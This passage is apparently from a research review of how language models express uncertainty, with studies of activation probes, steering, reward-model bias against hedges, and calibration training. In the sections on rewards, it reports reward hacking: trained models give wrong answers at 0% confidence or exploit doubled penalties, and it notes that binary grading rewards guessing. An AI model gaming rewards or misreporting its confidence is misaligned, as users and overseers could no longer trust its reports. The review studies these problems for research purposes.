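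The same result could arise if one habit affected both the model's ratings and its decisions to withdraw answers. For example, a model might give lower ratings to answers that contain unfamiliar names and also withdraw those answers more often, even when they are right. The remaining part of its confidence would then predict the decision but be unrelated to correctness. Kumaran repeated the analysis with controls for difficulty and correctness, but neither would remove the effect of such a habit. Changing only the familiarity of the name, while keeping the model's accuracy the same, would test for it directly.

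## What internal activations show

A model that says "90%" after every answer may have no information about which of its answers are wrong, or it may have that information and fail to express it. A better way of reporting uncertainty would help only in the second case. Tests that use only questions and answers can't always distinguish the two cases, so researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its next word.

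A language model processes text in a series of layers, between 28 and 62 in most of the models below. At each layer, each token has a list of activations, usually several thousand numbers, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. The last layer's activations at the last token determine the probability of each possible next token.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. A researcher might record a model's activations on 1,000 questions, grade its answers, and find the weighted sum of activations that best separates right answers from wrong ones. If the sum also separates them on new questions, the activations contain information about correctness. The weights define a direction, and shifting the activations in that direction raises the sum.

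A probe that predicts errors from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses that information. The probe learns from labels of which answers were correct, and the model doesn't have those labels. For example, the probe may predict errors from the rarity of a name, even if nothing in the model connects rarity with error. Tests of probes therefore need text-only baselines as much as tests of hedges do.

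Researchers find out what a model uses by changing its activations and watching its output. Steering adds a direction to the activations, such as the average difference between activations for confident and doubtful answers. Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Ablation removes a component's contribution, often by replacing its activations with their average over many questions. Any large disturbance can alter the output, so a convincing experiment also makes the same kind of change at an irrelevant token or in a random direction.

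### Information about difficulty before the answer

Models have a good deal of information about a question's difficulty before they start to answer. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models and compared the probes' predictions with difficulty ratings based on how people performed on competition mathematics problems. The best rank correlation was 0.88. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a linear probe to predict difficulty labels assigned by people.

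Lugoloobi and Russell's probes did much worse, at 0.58, on difficulty ratings derived from the success of language models, but those ratings covered a different set of problems. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues compared the two kinds of difficulty on the same competition problems. They measured each model's success rate over repeated attempts and added a baseline that used only the words in the problem. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and actual values, with GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort.

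| What the predictor estimates, and from what | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for people, from activations | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty for people, from words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| The model's own success, from activations | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own success, from words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

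Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models represent human difficulty more accessibly than their own chance of success. But when the target changes from human difficulty to the model's own success, the word baseline's performance drops at least as much as the probe's, so the model's success may just be harder to predict from anything. The probes still beat the baseline in every column, so the activations do contain information that the baseline misses.

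The probes also predicted success less well when GPT-OSS reasoned for longer. A model that will write pages of reasoning may not yet have settled on an answer when it finishes reading the question, so a weak signal at that point doesn't mean the model failed to report something. GPT-OSS also failed less often at higher effort, which left fewer failures to predict.

Neither study tested whether the models use this information when they express doubt, but Lugoloobi and Russell steered one small model along the difficulty direction. Steering it towards "easy" shortened its solutions and improved its accuracy, so the direction affects how that model solves problems.

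Other probes estimate correctness directly. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes outperformed stated confidence in three domains, usually with the best results around layers 16 to 24. Its comparison of layers uses calibration error, which favours probes because fitting them to marked answers brings their average estimate close to the model's accuracy, while stated confidence is not corrected in this way.

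In simple tasks, models can use their internal evidence very well to decide when to abstain. Kumaran, Patraucean and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested four models on three visual discrimination tasks and one memory task. The scores behind the models' answer probabilities behaved like a graded measure of evidence. When the models could abstain, they withheld low-confidence answers almost optimally, and nearly all the answers they gave were right. The abstentions were therefore highly content-sensitive, but this result doesn't show whether the same is true of the numbers a model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

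### How Gemma 3 27B produces its stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, by Kumaran and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of those written ratings. Their prompt gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break, and then asked for one of ten labels, from "no chance" to "almost certain". The last token of the prompt was a colon, after which the model wrote its label. Gemma had answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its labels had an AUROC of 0.71.

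The line break matters because a token's activations can't depend on later text. Any confidence signal there must have formed before the model reached the request for a rating. The researchers tested for such a signal in several steps:

1. They steered the model by adding the difference between high- and low-confidence activations at one token and layer at a time. At the line break, this changed the rating most in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, it worked best in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break, it had no effect.
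2. They replaced the answer with averaged activations, which reduced confident ratings to the lowest label. Patching the original activations back in at the line break restored part of the lost confidence.
3. They replaced the activations at either the line break or the colon with an average over other questions. Both changes partly disrupted the ratings.
4. They moved line-break activations between questions. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two answers of similar confidence had no such directional effect, so the activations carried more than the content of the answer.
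5. They blocked attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, cutting the colon off from the line break changed the digit in about 21% of cases. Cutting it off from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Cutting the line break off from the answer changed about 20%, with the peak in earlier layers.

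Together, these results suggest that Gemma forms an assessment just after the answer, stores it at the line break, and retrieves it when writing a rating. This is probably not the only route, since blocking the link between the colon and the line break left most digits unchanged. Blocking it had no effect with the longer ten-label prompt, where more than a hundred tokens of instructions could pass the information along.

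The line break played a similar role with a 0–100 scale, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. It also did so in every test of Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, except the averaging test, perhaps because Magistral's written reasoning also contained the same information.

Gemma's ratings therefore depended on the answer, whereas those of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B mostly stayed high when Seo, Lim and Kim replaced the answer with padding. The two research groups used different prompts and different replacements for the answer, so the contrast may not be due to the models.

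Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the line-break activations explained a further 38%. The researchers take this as evidence that the confidence ratings reflect a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question than token probabilities alone provide.

A richer signal is not necessarily more accurate, though. Average token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the stated ratings, so much of the extra variation may concern something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran later found evidence for this in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The model's internal state just after the answer predicted whether it would keep or withdraw that answer, before the choice had been mentioned. This state differed more between kept and withdrawn answers than between right and wrong ones,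 and the directions for the decision and for correctness were nearly at right angles. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed which answers the model withdrew.

The Gemma experiments also illustrate the limits of probes. Probes could decode both correctness and stated confidence at several tokens where steering did not change the rating, including the one just after the line break.

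### Components that inflate confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation with the correct answer in its place. They selected the cases in which this substitution sharply reduced the model's preference for high ratings over low ones, and traced the difference to particular attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately.

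A small part of each network accounted for most of its preference for high numbers. On two sets of open questions, removing 3,000 of the network's more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same for all three sets of questions.

In Qwen, the confidence components differed mostly from those that retrieved the answer, and the reported overlap implies that the two lists of ten shared only three. In further tests with substituted answers, the confidence components responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was true. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these components may impose high confidence by default.

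Because of how the cases were selected, some of the traced signal may instead be confidence in false beliefs. A model that holds a false belief should become less confident when the correct answer replaces its own.

The selection also left out wrong answers for which substituting the correct answer raised confidence. When the researchers traced those cases separately, none of the ten most important components matched the first ten. These models were thus somewhat sensitive to the truth, but through different components.

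### Size, prompt or measure

Model size can explain only part of the difference. Gemma 3 27B is nine times as large as the models that Zhao and colleagues mainly studied, and larger models may assess their answers better. But both groups repeated their work on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, where one found the stored confidence and the other found the inflating components.

The prompts may have contributed. Zhao and colleagues presented the answer as the model's own earlier message, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that doing this raises stated confidence. In the Gemma experiments, the answer was in the same text as the question and the request. The choice between labels and numbers probably matters less, since Gemma's ratings on a 0–100 scale had an AUROC of 0.73.

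The most important difference is that the Gemma experiments were designed to explain why some ratings are higher than others, while Zhao and colleagues tried to explain why the ratings of selected wrong answers are so high. A single model can have both ratings that vary with the item and a bias that raises them all, like the version of model B that says 90% or 99%.

The locations fit this explanation, since the components that inflate confidence act at the last token of the prompt, where Gemma retrieves its stored assessment. They might add confidence while writing out a value that formed earlier. Applying both methods to the same model and questions would test this.

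### Whether the repaired confidence is constant

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct the overconfidence in two ways. Mean ablation replaced the outputs of the ten most important components at the last token with fixed averages. Steering subtracted an "overconfidence" direction from those outputs with a chosen strength. For Llama on PopQA, ablation cut the calibration error from 0.570 to 0.018.

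A constant confidence could achieve this too, as with the model that always gives "70%". If the constant equals the model's accuracy, a, its Brier score is a(1 − a). Llama appears to have answered about 20.3% of the questions correctly, so the benchmark is 0.203 × 0.797, or about 0.162.

| Change to Llama 3.2 3B | Calibration error | Brier score | Difference from the constant's 0.162 |
|---|---|---|---|
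| None | 0.570 | 0.495 | +0.333 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 | −0.001 |
| Steering, strength 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 | +0.027 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 | −0.016 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 | −0.001 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 | +0.001 |

After mean ablation, Llama's stated confidence had almost exactly the same Brier score as answering "20%" every time. This comparison is approximate, because one percentage point of accuracy changes the constant answer's score by about 0.006. But ablation and the stronger steering settings all produced Brier scores between 0.161 and 0.163, as would be expected if the ratings had settled near a single value. The interventions removed the overconfidence, but the uncertainty Llama then expressed was close to formulaic.

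Steering at a strength of 0.5 had a higher calibration error than ablation but did better overall, with a Brier score 0.016 lower than the constant's. The reliability term of the Brier score is at least the square of the calibration error, which is 0.004 here, so resolution must be at least 0.016 + 0.004, or about 0.020. The ratings therefore accounted for roughly 12% or more of the variation in correctness. Steering subtracted the same direction for every question, so the differences between ratings must have come from the model's own processing.

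Llama thus had some information about which of its answers were wrong, which a moderate correction preserved and a stronger one erased. The paper reports no AUROC for the original ratings, so they may have ranked the answers equally well. Differences between types of question could also account for part of the 12%.

The repair worked less well on MMLU, where Qwen's best Brier score after correction was 0.263. That is still worse than the 0.25 it would get on any set of questions by always answering "50%".

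### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

If a model has information about its errors but doesn't report it, its activations should represent accuracy and stated confidence differently. Miao and Ungar (2026) tested this in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B, one probe predicted how often the model would answer each question correctly and explained 55% of the variation on new questions. Another predicted stated confidence and explained 85% of its variation. The two probes' directions in activation space were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 (a right angle has a cosine of 0).

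Perpendicular directions alone are weak evidence that two quantities are unrelated. In a table of people's measurements, for example, height and weight are separate columns and therefore perpendicular axes, yet tall people tend to weigh more. The two probes also used activations from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a rating.

A further analysis on matched activations addresses much of this problem. Directions chosen to predict accuracy explained at most 5.6% of the variation in stated confidence (a correlation of about 0.24). The activations therefore contained information about accuracy that stated confidence barely reflected.

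Finding the directions from differences between average activations instead gave a cosine of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, a substantial overlap in a space with thousands of dimensions. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell to as low as −0.63, which Miao and Ungar call "reasoning contamination". The model's written reasoning cannot have caused this reversal, because the researchers took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the prompt asked for the rating first. The instruction to solve the problem might have caused it.

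Their correction used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer the rating for each question, and it reduced the calibration error of Mistral 7B from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. Miao and Ungar conclude that models know when they are likely to be wrong but fail to report it. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because the probe learned which activations go with errors from answers marked right or wrong, and steering made the model state the probe's estimate. A model without access to those marks may have no way to make the same estimate.

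Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a similar direction for doubt expressed in prose. They compared a model's activations at the end of questions it had answered with the most doubt and with the least. Steering along the difference made answers sound more or less doubtful in three models, and a direction from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets. Because the two groups contained different questions, the direction may partly represent features of the questions, such as rare names.

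This verbal doubt was only moderately related to semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. The PopQA figure is misleading because repeated refusals again count as agreement, and the model declined 43% of the questions. The 70-billion-parameter version declined only 14%, and its correlation was 0.59.

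Ji and colleagues then used the direction to add doubt to answers that a detector had flagged as probably wrong, steering more where semantic entropy exceeded the doubt expressed. The table shows the share of all questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered both wrongly and confidently. It also includes a control in which they pushed the activations in random directions.

| Questions | No steering | Random directions | Doubt direction |
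|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

Steering in a random direction achieved about three quarters of the improvement on TriviaQA and between a third and two fifths on NQ-Open and PopQA. The direction clearly matters on the latter two sets, but some of the benefit comes from disturbing any answer that the detector flags. Because the detector selects which answers to change, the result doesn't show that the model's own doubt had become more sensitive to the item.

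### Words, abstentions and numbers inside one model

A model may also report its uncertainty well in one form and badly in another. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, the August 2026 study that used puzzles about hidden objects, compared three forms of report in Qwen3-4B. In 300 of the puzzles, the clues left more than one possibility. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these when it completed a sentence in words, in 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

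The researchers then used a second, specially trained model to help identify features, which are patterns in the activations. They selected 20 features that were more active in the uncertain puzzles and made the model more likely to use words such as "might". Suppressing these features cut correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%. When the researchers suppressed the 20 strongest certainty features instead, expressions of certainty stayed at 100%. The model therefore seems to express certainty by default, with a small group of features overriding this when the clues are insufficient.

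When the override was too weak, boosting the features to at least 2.5 times their normal level corrected 32 of 34 wording errors in the sentence task. A threefold boost also changed 30 of 82 wrongly certain answers to "I don't know". This second result is better evidence of a shared signal, because the researchers had chosen the features for their effect on the wording in the sentence task. The same threefold boost moved only one of 241 wrong ratings below 5.

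The numeric task is somewhat ambiguous because the prompt asked for a rating without first asking for an answer. A model could choose 5 because it is certain that the clues don't settle the question, or it could write 5 out of habit. In the cases counted as errors, the model gave that digit an average probability of 95%. Asking for a "yes" or "no" first, and then for confidence in that answer, would separate the two explanations. Either way, the ratings did not show the uncertainty that the same model usually expressed in words.

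## Where formulaic doubt comes from and whether training removes it

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it on example conversations, people's preferences between answers, and tasks whose answers a program can check. Researchers have proposed causes of formulaic doubt at each of these stages, but they have rarely tested them by changing the training and measuring the effect.

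### Round numbers in the training text

Ulmer and colleagues attribute models' poorly calibrated confidence figures to biases in the data they learn from. They cite counts of the numbers in The Pile, a large collection of training text, and in a corpus of British English. Some numbers were far more common than others, and in the British corpus small numbers and multiples of five and ten were especially frequent.

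Dai and Wang looked for evidence in the token probabilities of Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B that the preference for round numbers comes from training text. Multiples of five made up 92% and 94% of the probability on the most likely tokens on the 0–100 scale, and 67% and 70% on the 0–20 scale. These shares correlated at more than 0.9 with how often the models wrote round numbers, which Dai and Wang consider consistent with a cause in the training text. But a model writes its numbers according to these probabilities, so the correlation would be high whatever the cause.

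The explanation is therefore still a conjecture, and it is probably incomplete. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares the numbers that base and instruction-tuned models choose from a range. Base models chose multiples of ten about as often as chance would predict, while tuned models almost never did when the range went up to 100. Later training can evidently create a tendency to avoid round numbers, the opposite of the preference for them in stated confidence.

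In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to trace stated confidence to particular training examples. For each question, they retrieved some examples that shared words with the question and answer, and others that shared words with the request for a confidence rating. They estimated an example's influence by comparing how training on it and training on the model's response would each change the model. Their results imply that the example sharing words with the question and answer was more influential in about 44% of comparisons for OLMo 2 13B and 59% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

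The researchers suggest that the larger model may imitate the language of confidence without relying on relevant content. However, leaving the stated number out of the calculation hardly changed the results, so the method can't explain why a model wrote 90% instead of 60%.

### Raters who mark down hedges

Many developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, this training pushes the language model toward dropping hedges.

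Experiments show that reward models have this bias. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached different confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models consistently rated an answer higher when its confidence score was higher, even if it was the worse answer of a pair. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and tested five reward models. All five scored wrong answers higher without the phrase than with it. Adding the phrase to the right answer reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

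The bias may begin with the human raters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined preference data and found that raters marked down hedges. They did not favor certainty in itself, since emphatic wording was slightly more common in the answers they rejected. The paper also found that models trained on preferences used more emphatic expressions than hedges, while base and instruction-tuned models did the opposite.

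That last comparison is the main evidence connecting the raters to the finished models, but it is weaker than the evidence from experiments on reward models because the models it compares may differ in other ways. The bias also explains why hedges are scarce better than it explains why they don't vary with the item. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, instruction-tuned models were more overconfident than base models but no less item-sensitive.

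Fein and colleagues found that reward models had some information about individual items, which their general bias obscured. They removed the direction in the activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones. Each reward model then preferred direct wording on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording where it had ranked them wrongly.

### Grading that gives no credit for doubt

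Tests of language models usually give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that guessing is always the best strategy under such a scheme. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

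They also showed how the scheme can discourage a useful change. Four frontier models answered each SimpleQA question twice and withheld the answer if the two attempts disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so the change made it worse under the usual scheme. With one point deducted for each error, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern.

Kalai and colleagues showed mathematically that the incentive exists. They did not train models under different schemes, so the claim that it has made models reluctant to express doubt remains a plausible conjecture.

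Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) come closer to a test in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two passages, and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.54 before training. Its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37. A model that always says "100%" would get the same scores, because its calibration error and Brier score would both equal its share of wrong answers, here 37%. On six other sets of questions, accuracy was 53.9% and both scores were 0.46, which fits the same pattern.

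After training on correctness alone, the model's stated confidence was almost completely formulaic. But it was nearly as formulaic before training, so the experiment doesn't show where the model's habit of giving high numbers came from.

### Teaching Gemma its own success rate

Researchers have also tried to train models to express doubt directly. A model trained this way may only learn to give "60%" as habitually as it used to give "100%". Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, the small model that nearly always gave the maximum confidence, and had one failure and one partial success.

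Gemma first answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of right answers set a target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained Gemma to give the answer it had given most often, along with the target confidence, and tested it on 1,000 other trivia questions.

Despite their name, the paper's "self-consistency" targets cannot be calculated without an answer key. If Gemma gives the same wrong answer ten times, its intrinsic confidence is 100% but its target is 5%. The training therefore supplied information about which answers were true, and agreement between samples cannot provide that.

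In his preregistered version, Cacioli kept only the questions for which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching Gemma errors. Of the remaining 1,107 questions, 963 had a target of 95%, so a model could match most of these targets by writing "95%" every time. In a later, exploratory version, he used all 2,000 questions, including 729 with a target of 5%.

| | Before training | Registered version | Exploratory version | Exploratory version, shuffled targets |
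|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 | 0.501 |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% | |

Gemma's AUROC of 0.774 is respectable for any method, since Yona and colleagues find that published confidence signals mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Gemma reached this score using almost only two confidence values. It gave 5% to 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% to 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right. Both values are too extreme, but they account for about 30% of the variation in correctness. They reflect the training, in which 85% of the targets were 5% or 95%.

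Accuracy fell by 7.5 points in this run and by 7.6 points in the registered version, which had hardly any wrong answers in its training data. Something common to both runs, rather than the wrong answers, probably caused the drop. The training changed Gemma's answers as well as its confidence, so some of the gain in AUROC could come from answers that had become easier to sort into right and wrong.

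### Why the shuffled control matters

A formula that ignores the item has an AUROC of about 0.5, so the exploratory model had learned something more. But the rise in AUROC alone doesn't show what caused it. Training Gemma to write varied numbers, whatever those numbers were, might have been enough to bring out information it already had.

To test this, Cacioli trained another copy of Gemma on the same questions, answers and confidence values, but reassigned the values to the questions at random. The training data had the same format and just as many low values, and this copy fitted it about as well as the first copy fitted its own. But its AUROC on new questions was 0.501, which is about chance. Only the pairing of values with questions differed between the two runs, so the gain must have depended on that pairing.

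The control doesn't show what Gemma learned from the pairing. If questions about obscure people usually had a target of 5%, Gemma could have learned to write "5%" after any rare name. Shuffling the targets across all questions destroys that pattern too, so a formula based on rare names would pass the test. As with hedges, shuffling only within groups of similar questions would be a stricter test. Training on right and wrong answers to the same question, as *ADVICE* did, is another safeguard, because a rule based on the question alone would give both answers the same confidence.

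Cacioli's probes suggest that Gemma had the necessary information before the training. He trained six probes on the unmodified model's activations, at three layers and two tokens. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, and the best probe used the middle layer at the last token of the answer. The fine-tuned model's confidence did worse than that probe, so the training may only have taught Gemma to report what its activations already contained.

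But the question's wording alone might explain both results. Seo, Lee and Yeo's text-only classifier did about as well on other sets of questions, and Cacioli did not test such a baseline.

### Hedges matched to repeated answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge without using an answer key. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, works as follows:

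1. The model answers each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times.
2. For each answer, the researchers calculate the share of the other nine that do not contradict it.
3. This share determines one of nine expressions, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% and "very likely" for 80% to 90%.
4. A second language model works the expression into the answer, and the researchers fine-tune the first model on the results.

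Training raised OLMo 2 13B's faithfulness score, cMFG, from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking the untrained model to hedge raised it only to 0.58. After training, OLMo 2 7B reached 0.79 and Tülu 3 8B reached 0.71. A simpler variant, which added a sentence such as "It is likely" after the answer, produced smaller gains for all three models.

A model that always sounds half-sure would get a cMFG of 0.75, so a score of 0.78 is weak evidence by itself. Eikema and colleagues also report how often the trained model used each expression, and from those frequencies the expected cMFG would be about 0.63 if the expressions were assigned to answers at random. This assumes that every level of confidence occurs and that the judge rates each expression at its intended level on the scale. The actual score is 0.15 higher, so the hedges evidently follow the model's intrinsic confidence. By contrast, MetaFaith's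 prompts raised faithfulness scores while making hedges harder to tell apart.

The published examples also show the hedge changing with the answer. When asked who directed the film *Anything Else*, the trained model usually answered Woody Allen and rated that "very likely", but in one sample it gave an implausible name and rated it "almost impossible". A formula based on the question's wording would have produced the same hedge for both answers.

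However, the low end of the scale produces odd sentences. The trained model used "impossible" in 34% of its answers. Most readers would take "It is impossible that she wrote it" as a denial, but on this scale, it marks a guess with little support. The training lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.3 points, depending on the set of questions.

### Rewarding honest numbers

Developers can also reward a model for accurate confidence. A proper scoring rule is one that gives the best expected score for stating the true probability. The Brier score has this property. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected penalty is

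p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is lowest when q equals p. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not a proper penalty. Its expected value, p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, is linear in q, so the expected penalty is lowest at a stated confidence of 0% or 100% unless p is one half.

A model trained only with the Brier penalty can avoid the penalty by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B this way in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

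Damani and colleagues avoid this by adding one point for a right answer. An honest model can then expect p − p(1 − p), which is p², so a better answer always earns more. If the penalty counts double, the expected reward is p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so a deliberately wrong answer earns more. When Tan and colleagues doubled the penalty, accuracy on the hardest group of HotpotQA questions with missing passages was 10%, compared with 20% under the single penalty. Training runs with this kind of loophole could end with the model answering "Unknown" at a confidence of 0.

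*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives essentially the same reward by averaging over users who differ in how much risk of error they accept. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this reward with a second confidence score, for the model's reasoning.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.03, its AUROC was 0.69 and its accuracy was 62.1%. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone. More than four fifths of that improvement is possible without distinguishing between questions, because a model with the same accuracy would score 0.235 by giving 62% confidence every time. The rest implies that the stated confidence accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in correctness. A model could therefore achieve most of the improvement by learning a new formula. The model that Wang and colleagues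 trained with a similar penalty seems to have done this.

Part of the AUROC of 0.69 may also come from the design of the test. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the questions. A model can lower its confidence whenever a passage is missing. That response is content-sensitive, but it doesn't require the model to judge its own knowledge.

### Transfer to new subjects

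| Training | Measure | Similar questions, before and after | Other question sets, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioli, trivia | AUROC | 0.55, 0.77 | 0.54, 0.62 |
| Eikema and colleagues, PopQA | cMFG | 0.52, 0.78 | 0.53, 0.76–0.77 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | AUROC | 0.54, 0.69 | 0.54, 0.68 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | AUROC | 0.56, 0.67 | 0.53, 0.60 |

The results for Faithful Uncertainty Tuning look the most stable, but all three of its question sets consist of short factual questions. The results show that the training's effect isn't limited to PopQA, but they provide little evidence about mathematics or long answers.

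Cacioli's model kept about a third of its gain on MMLU. Even that figure is uncertain, because the model's accuracy there apparently rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, and brief training on trivia is unlikely to have added so much knowledge. The rise may instead be due to the changed answer format and to Cacioli's use of a different program to read each model's responses. The shuffled control is little help, since only 66 of its 498 responses were readable.

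The HotpotQA training gives the best evidence of transfer. Its AUROC of 0.68 is an average over six separate sets, so differences in difficulty between the sets cannot have produced it. The ranking of answers transferred better than the level of confidence, with a calibration error of 0.21 on the new sets. Training on mathematics transferred less well. A separate classifier that Damani and colleagues trained to predict errors in mathematics did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics and 0.55 on other subjects, so most of what it had learned was specific to mathematics.

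Damani and colleagues also added up the model's confidence in the different answers it gave to the same question. After the HotpotQA training, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On other datasets they were often higher, so the model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

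## A test procedure from raw answers to a verdict

A formulaic expression of uncertainty can pass almost any single test for content sensitivity. The procedure below therefore orders the tests so that later ones detect formulaic expressions that earlier ones miss. Nobody has validated this proposed sequence as a whole.

1. Remove responses that contain no answer and any values that software supplied, then grade the rest by a rule chosen in advance.
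2. Count how often each level of doubt occurs, overall and in each subject.
3. Measure item sensitivity overall, within each subject, and among questions whose wording makes them look equally risky.
4. Compare the doubt with the model's intrinsic confidence and with population difficulty.
5. Change the wording and the answer, one at a time.
6. Repeat the main tests on new questions.

This example uses invented data to show the arithmetic. A model answers 420 questions in each of three subjects, with a separate conversation for each question. A judge sorts the answers into those with no hedge, a mild hedge ("probably") or a strong one ("I'm not certain"). After cleaning, 400 answers remain in each subject.

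| Subject | Wrong: none / mild / strong | Right: none / mild / strong |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 24 / 12 / 4 | 324 / 27 / 9 |
| Chemistry | 52 / 36 / 12 | 240 / 45 / 15 |
| Medicine | 20 / 72 / 108 | 20 / 126 / 54 |
| All | 96 / 120 / 124 | 584 / 198 / 78 |

### Cleaning and counting

Of the 60 missing responses, 44 are refusals and 16 broke off before giving an answer. The software had recorded all 60 as wrong answers without a hedge. Keeping them would raise the number of wrong answers from 340 to 400 and lower the share of them that are hedged from 72% to 61%, so the model would look less sensitive than it is.

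The tester can't grade a refusal, but can require an answer to those 44 questions in a separate run. If the model gets them wrong more often than other questions in the same subject, its refusals were at least partly content-sensitive.

The grading rule also affects measured accuracy. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, graded the same answers from five open models in two ways. Requiring an exact match with the answer key lowered accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points on three sets of questions. A tester who chose the rule after seeing the results could pick the one that made the model look better.

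The counts show no blanket pattern overall, since 57% of the answers have no hedge. In medicine, however, 90% have one.

### Sensitivity within each subject

For all 1,200 answers, phi is (244 × 584 − 96 × 276) / √(340 × 860 × 520 × 680), or 0.36. That is better than most of the real models in earlier examples, but much of the correlation comes from differences between subjects.

| Subject | Hedge rate on wrong answers | Hedge rate on right answers | Difference (95% interval) | Phi |
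|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 40% | 10% | 0.30 (0.15 to 0.45) | 0.27 |
| Chemistry | 48% | 20% | 0.28 (0.17 to 0.39) | 0.27 |
| Medicine | 90% | 90% | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) | 0.00 |

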